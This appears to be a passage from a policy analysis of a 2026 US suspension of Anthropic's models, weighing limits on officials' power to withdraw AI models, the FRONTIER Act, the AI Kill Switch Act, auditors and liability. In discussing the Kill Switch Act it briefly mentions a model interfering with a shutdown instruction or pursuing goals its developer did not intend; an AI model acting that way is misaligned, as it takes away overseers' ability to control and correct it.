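The lost sales were small by comparison. Losing all its revenue for 18 days would have cost Anthropic about $2.3 billion at the second quarter's average rate. The actual loss was far smaller because the company withdrew only two models, which had been on sale for three days. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) adds that Anthropic was probably subsidising their use at that stage, so switching them off saved it some money. The forecaster feared a longer conflict, which suggests that the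 threat of another suspension matters much more to a lab than the one it has already been through.

The risk that officials could withdraw Anthropic's models didn't stop investors from buying its shares. On 18 November the company priced them at $83 each, above its planned range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). Seven suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Nobody can tell from one price how much more investors would have paid without the risk of withdrawal.

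The company's valuation indicates how strong the incentive could be. If losing its permission would cost the company a tenth of its value, or $150 billion, cutting the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth $1.5 billion to its shareholders.

### What else changed

The share offering is one of several other explanations for Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic submitted its draft registration papers on 1 June, the day before the executive order. Bove pointed out in July that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale, so the company had an unusually strong reason to please officials between June and November. The offering also required Anthropic to tell investors about its risks, which may explain some of its candour. If Anthropic cooperates less with officials now that it has the money, the offering was probably responsible for much of its earlier cooperation.

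Anthropic has other disputes with the federal government. A district court ruled in August that the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry. The company also told investors that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom might attract antitrust scrutiny. A lab in this position would be careful with officials even if Commerce had promised never to restrict another model.

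However, a strong rival that American officials can't suspend gives American labs a reason to release sooner, and may make officials less willing to suspend anyone. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent test. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who had defended the June order, responded to Kimi K3 by warning that the United States would lose the race "if we bog ourselves down".

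Faster progress could explain both more safety work and faster releases. In its November filing, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Under its safety policy, reaching that threshold brings extra precautions. If Anthropic now spends more on safety, it may simply be following that policy as its models improve.

A comparison with labs that faced no such threat would help separate these causes, but every American frontier lab has had reason to fear a similar letter since June. Chinese labs have not faced this threat, but they answer to a different government and publish little about their safety work.

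## Which limits on discretion would keep the threat and reduce the harm?

### The case for discretion

Some discretion is worth keeping, because lawmakers can't list in advance every way an AI model might be dangerous. Suppose a model would stay on sale for ten months unless officials withdrew it. It has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and officials find out after one month whether it is. The public gains $1 billion a month if the model is safe and loses $3 billion a month if it is dangerous. On average, the public gains $2 billion if officials can never withdraw the model, and $7.4 billion if they can withdraw it as soon as they know it is dangerous.

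A published rule requiring officials to withdraw any model with certain faults could secure much of this benefit. But if the rule covered only half the possible dangers, the average gain would be $4.7 billion. Full discretion would then be worth $2.7 billion more, if labs were just as careful under it. That advantage would disappear if uncertainty about officials' decisions discouraged safety work enough to raise the chance of a dangerous model to 41%.

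Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a more general reason for keeping options open. In their model, many sectors can adopt a new technology that raises productivity but may do harm, and society learns about the harm over time. The best approach is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that don't bear all the harm they cause won't choose the best pace themselves.

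This result depends on how society learns about harms. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that if regulators learn mainly by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better because harms are discovered sooner. That is an argument against long reviews before release, but it also makes the power to react afterwards more valuable. Both results favour a government that can change its policy as it learns, but neither gives it a reason to hide its current policy from the labs.

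Labs can also work around a fixed threshold. Several laws and bills cover only models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, warns that a lab can keep a training run just below the threshold, and that further training that uses little compute can give a model new abilities without crossing it. She would still publish a threshold, but only as a first screen. Officials would also test for dangerous abilities and update the criteria as the technology changed.

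### What a good limit does

A limit on officials' power can prevent unjustified withdrawals, justified ones or both. Suppose officials would withdraw a model for a safety fault 30% of the time if the lab is careless and 10% if it is careful. Separately, there is a 50% chance that they would withdraw it for reasons unrelated to safety. If the two risks are independent, the gap between a careless lab's chance of withdrawal and a careful lab's (q0 − q1) is

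(0.30 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.10

With $4 billion at stake, the lab would spend up to $400 million on safety. The table shows how two limits would change that.

| Limit | Chance of withdrawal if careless | Chance of withdrawal if careful | Most the lab would spend on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% | $400 million |
| Prevents half of the withdrawals unrelated to safety | 47.5% | 32.5% | $600 million |
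| Prevents half of all withdrawals | 36% | 29% | $300 million |

If a limit prevents justified and unjustified license withdrawals equally, it protects the lab but gives it less reason to be careful than having no limit would. Limits can also make a government more likely to keep its word by reducing what it gains from breaking it.

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 show what such limits could look like. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model in an emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power.

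### Published triggers and smaller steps

In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get a licence. Published triggers would let a lab spend its money on work that affects the decision, which would widen the gap. They would also make it obvious when officials broke their own rules, so a breach would do more damage to the government's reputation.

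Publishing the triggers needn't reveal secret tests. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published export thresholds for encryption and computer performance while keeping its assessment methods classified.

The trigger under the FRONTIER Act is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes as a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people or does at least $1 billion of property damage. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it isn't otherwise publicly available. If this law had been in force in June, Commerce would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that weaker models on the market could produce the same results as Fable 5.

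The Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after an incident, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, or a model's unintended conduct killing at least ten people or doing at least $100 million of damage. Officials couldn't have suspended Fable 5 under this bill merely because someone had found a way past its safeguards. But acting only after an incident may be too late if the first one is a catastrophe. Labs would also have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them, which would give them some reason not to look hard for incidents. The definition of an incident also includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. That could cover fairly minor misbehaviour, so the bill may limit officials less than it first appears to.

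A government can carry out a threat more easily if it can take smaller steps before fully withdrawing a model. In the earlier example, the government didn't act because it would lose 60 by leaving a dangerous model on the market and 90 by withdrawing it. Suppose it could instead block one dangerous ability, losing 20 but removing 50 of the expected harm. With the remaining harm of 10, its total loss would be 30, so it would act. But the lab saves 100 by skipping the safety work, so this would deter it only if it would lose more than 100 from having that ability blocked.

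The Kill Switch Act lists possible steps, from slowing a model down or disabling one capability to shutting it off. Orders under the FRONTIER Act could likewise apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access. But officials who hesitate to ban a model may readily impose a small restriction, including to extract a concession. Smaller steps therefore work best when the conditions that trigger them are published.

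### Notice, expiry and the courts

The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to give a lab notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before issuing a first, provisional order. The Secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing.

A right to fix faults protects careful labs that missed something, but it can also protect careless ones. Suppose proper safety work costs $500 million and officials find a fault in 30% of careless labs' models. If a lab can always avoid withdrawal by doing the work once officials complain, skipping it at first costs an average of $150 million, and the public uses faulty models in the meantime. Officials could preserve the incentive to do the work early by offering the full repair period only to labs that reported the fault themselves or had a good record. The Kill Switch Act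 applies this idea to fines, since officials would have to consider a lab's previous violations and whether it disclosed the new one.

A restriction with an expiry date ends if officials do nothing. Lutnick's controls on Anthropic applied "until further notice", so the models stayed off the market until he acted. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days at most, and Commerce couldn't issue another on essentially the same facts. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the lab met them.

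These rules make it harder for officials to prolong a suspension while they bargain for something else. But the periods they allow are long for a product that may earn most of its money in nine months. A 45-day order would use up about a sixth of that time, and a 90-day order right after it would bring the total to about half. If the periods were much shorter, a careless lab might wait out the order, unless officials were ready to renew it.

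De Mooy wants a similar rule for reviews before release. If officials hadn't decided by a fixed date, the lab could release its model, and any further restriction would need a defined legal authority and a stated reason. This would prevent delay from becoming an unexplained refusal, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the reviewers were too short of staff to decide in time.

Court review helps most if it can happen while the order is still in effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab could ask Commerce for a hearing on a provisional order, and the department would have to prove its case and decide within 30 days. But a court couldn't review the order until Commerce made it final, except on constitutional grounds. A suspension as short as the one in June could therefore begin and end before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it. Once an order was final, a court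 could overturn it if it was unlawful or arbitrary, but filing a lawsuit wouldn't pause it.

The Kill Switch Act would let a lab go to an appeals court within 60 days of an order, without waiting for a final version. It would also give the lab 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. If the department didn't reply within five days, the request would count as refused.

The FRONTIER Act's most important limit may be that it would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could sue over an order that bypassed the procedure. That limit would close much of the route Commerce used in June, but officials could still cite another danger, such as espionage, or a risk too small to count as catastrophic. Courts would then have to determine the real reason. The clause also wouldn't stop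 officials from privately asking a lab to delay a launch, as they did with OpenAI.

### Who decides and who checks

An independent agency could keep promises better than a minister if its head served longer and the president couldn't easily dismiss them. In the lab game, an official with a one-in-four chance of leaving each year had a discount factor of 0.71, just below the 0.72 needed to keep a promise. A one-in-seven chance would raise the discount factor to 0.81. An independent head would also have less reason to punish a lab for quarrelling with another department.

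An independent regulator is still tempted to change the terms. EU law gave decisions about telephone networks to independent national regulators, yet Grajek and Röller found that regulators opened those networks further to competitors after incumbents had invested more. An agency also needs enough staff to find real faults.

Neither House bill would create an independent agency. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, chosen by the Commerce Secretary, to write rules and oversee auditors, but the Commerce Secretary would make the final decision on emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to establish the office meant to run the system. Sexton (2026), writing for the think tank Third Way in *Check Before Launch*, raises a similar concern about CAISI, the government's existing testing centre. Sexton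 writes that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to test models systematically, and wants at least $100 million a year.

Outside auditors could examine work that officials seldom see. Suppose losing its permission would cost a lab $4 billion, and officials discover a serious failure in its alignment work only 10% of the time. If they always withdraw permission when they discover one, preventing the failure is worth $400 million to the lab. If auditors raised the chance of discovery to 50%, preventing the failure would be worth $2 billion.

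The FRONTIER Act would require the largest labs, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". This auditor would have access to internal records and staff, would also review models used only inside the lab, and would report at least every six months. It would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

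Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports this arrangement because private experts can update their methods more easily than Congress can update a law. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to meet the government's aims. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has also argued for private verification. Sexton cites Ball's view that private firms would balance oversight against commercial needs, and adds that the White House might find it harder to influence them.

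The main weakness is that each lab would choose and pay its own auditor. King expects auditors to compete on quality and to fear losing their licences. But he also says labs will avoid auditors known to be slow or expensive, and they might avoid strict ones for the same reason. The bill would let the government order extra assessments, which could expose a lenient auditor. Assigning auditors to labs, or paying them from a common fund, would address the conflict of interest more directly.

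### Liability and compensation

A government could reward compliance by protecting certified labs from some lawsuits (a "safe harbour"). This would widen the gap between what careless and careful labs can expect to lose, even if the chance of withdrawal stayed the same. A legislature can also make this protection hard for an official to take away. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended. This is some evidence that uncertain liability discourages innovation, but it doesn't show whether the implants became safer.

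A safe harbour becomes harmful if the safety work it requires is inadequate, because a lab that has qualified has less reason to deal with dangers the certificate doesn't cover. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* on California's AI policy, Weil, Arnold and Bullock (2025) call safe harbours "a risky bet" while the size of the danger is uncertain and nobody has identified robust ways to reduce it. A narrower safe harbour would cover only harms that the lab's auditor had specifically examined.

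Under the FRONTIER Act, someone hurt in a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This immunity might attract more firms to auditing, but they would have much less to lose from a careless report.

Compensation would reduce what the government gains from a hold-up. In the lab game, the government gets 50 by keeping its word and 180 by extracting concessions. If it had to pay the lab more than 130 after breaking its word, it would do better by keeping its word, even if the game were played only once.

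A lab that received full compensation after every withdrawal would have nothing to lose, so the threat would no longer encourage safety work. Labs should therefore be paid only if a court or an independent body finds that officials had no good grounds for the order. Even then, officials might leave a dangerous model on sale for fear of an expensive mistake, or refuse to admit an error. Neither House bill offers labs compensation for an emergency order.

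### Where the proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have made large labs publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to licensed auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators objected to that provision, and the sponsors narrowed it in the FRONTIER Act.

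Sexton thinks both versions leave out the most important decision, because neither requires anyone to judge whether a model is safe before its release. Third Way wants a mandatory review, run by CAISI or licensed auditors, with the power to block a model that fails. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

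| Proposal | When officials could stop a model | How long the restriction could last | Who could review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | When they find an imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Commerce, then a court once the order is final |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident | No set limit | Homeland Security, then a court |
| Third Way | When a model fails a review before release | A limited time, not specified | Not specified |
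| Center for American Progress | Left to Congress | Temporary, not specified | Courts, possibly Congress |

In September, the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

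Senators were working on a separate bill. The negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and limits on state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At the time, OpenAI was urging Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

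### Objections from both sides

Some critics would rather remove the power than limit it. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, opposes requiring labs to get approval before release. It warns that this or any later administration could use the June precedent against a company it disliked. A statute with good limits would address part of this objection, but it would also make the power permanent and give a hostile administration a firmer legal basis for using it. But without a statute, officials still have the export-control powers they used in June.

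Others fear that limits would protect the labs more than the public. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for mandatory independent audits, binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, and continued freedom for states to set stricter rules. Their concern applies to the FRONTIER Act because each lab would write its own safety framework, subject to the government's minimum requirements.

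A lab that knows exactly what officials will test may also do only that work. Schools deal with this problem by publishing a syllabus but keeping the exam questions secret. A regulator could similarly announce which dangers it would examine, what kind of evidence it would accept and how a lab could appeal, while keeping the tests themselves classified and changing them regularly. Labs would then know which dangers to work on, but would still have some reason to leave a safety margin.

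### Published rules in Europe and California

Under the European Union's AI Act, labs can read their duties before they start training, but officials still have to use judgement about restricting models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

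California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies more on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't give regulators the power to withdraw a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so even if careless labs were always caught and careful ones never fined, avoiding a violation would save a lab at most $1 million in fines. Clear rules make it easier to see which conduct avoids a penalty, but they can't make up for a penalty that is too small to motivate investment in safety.
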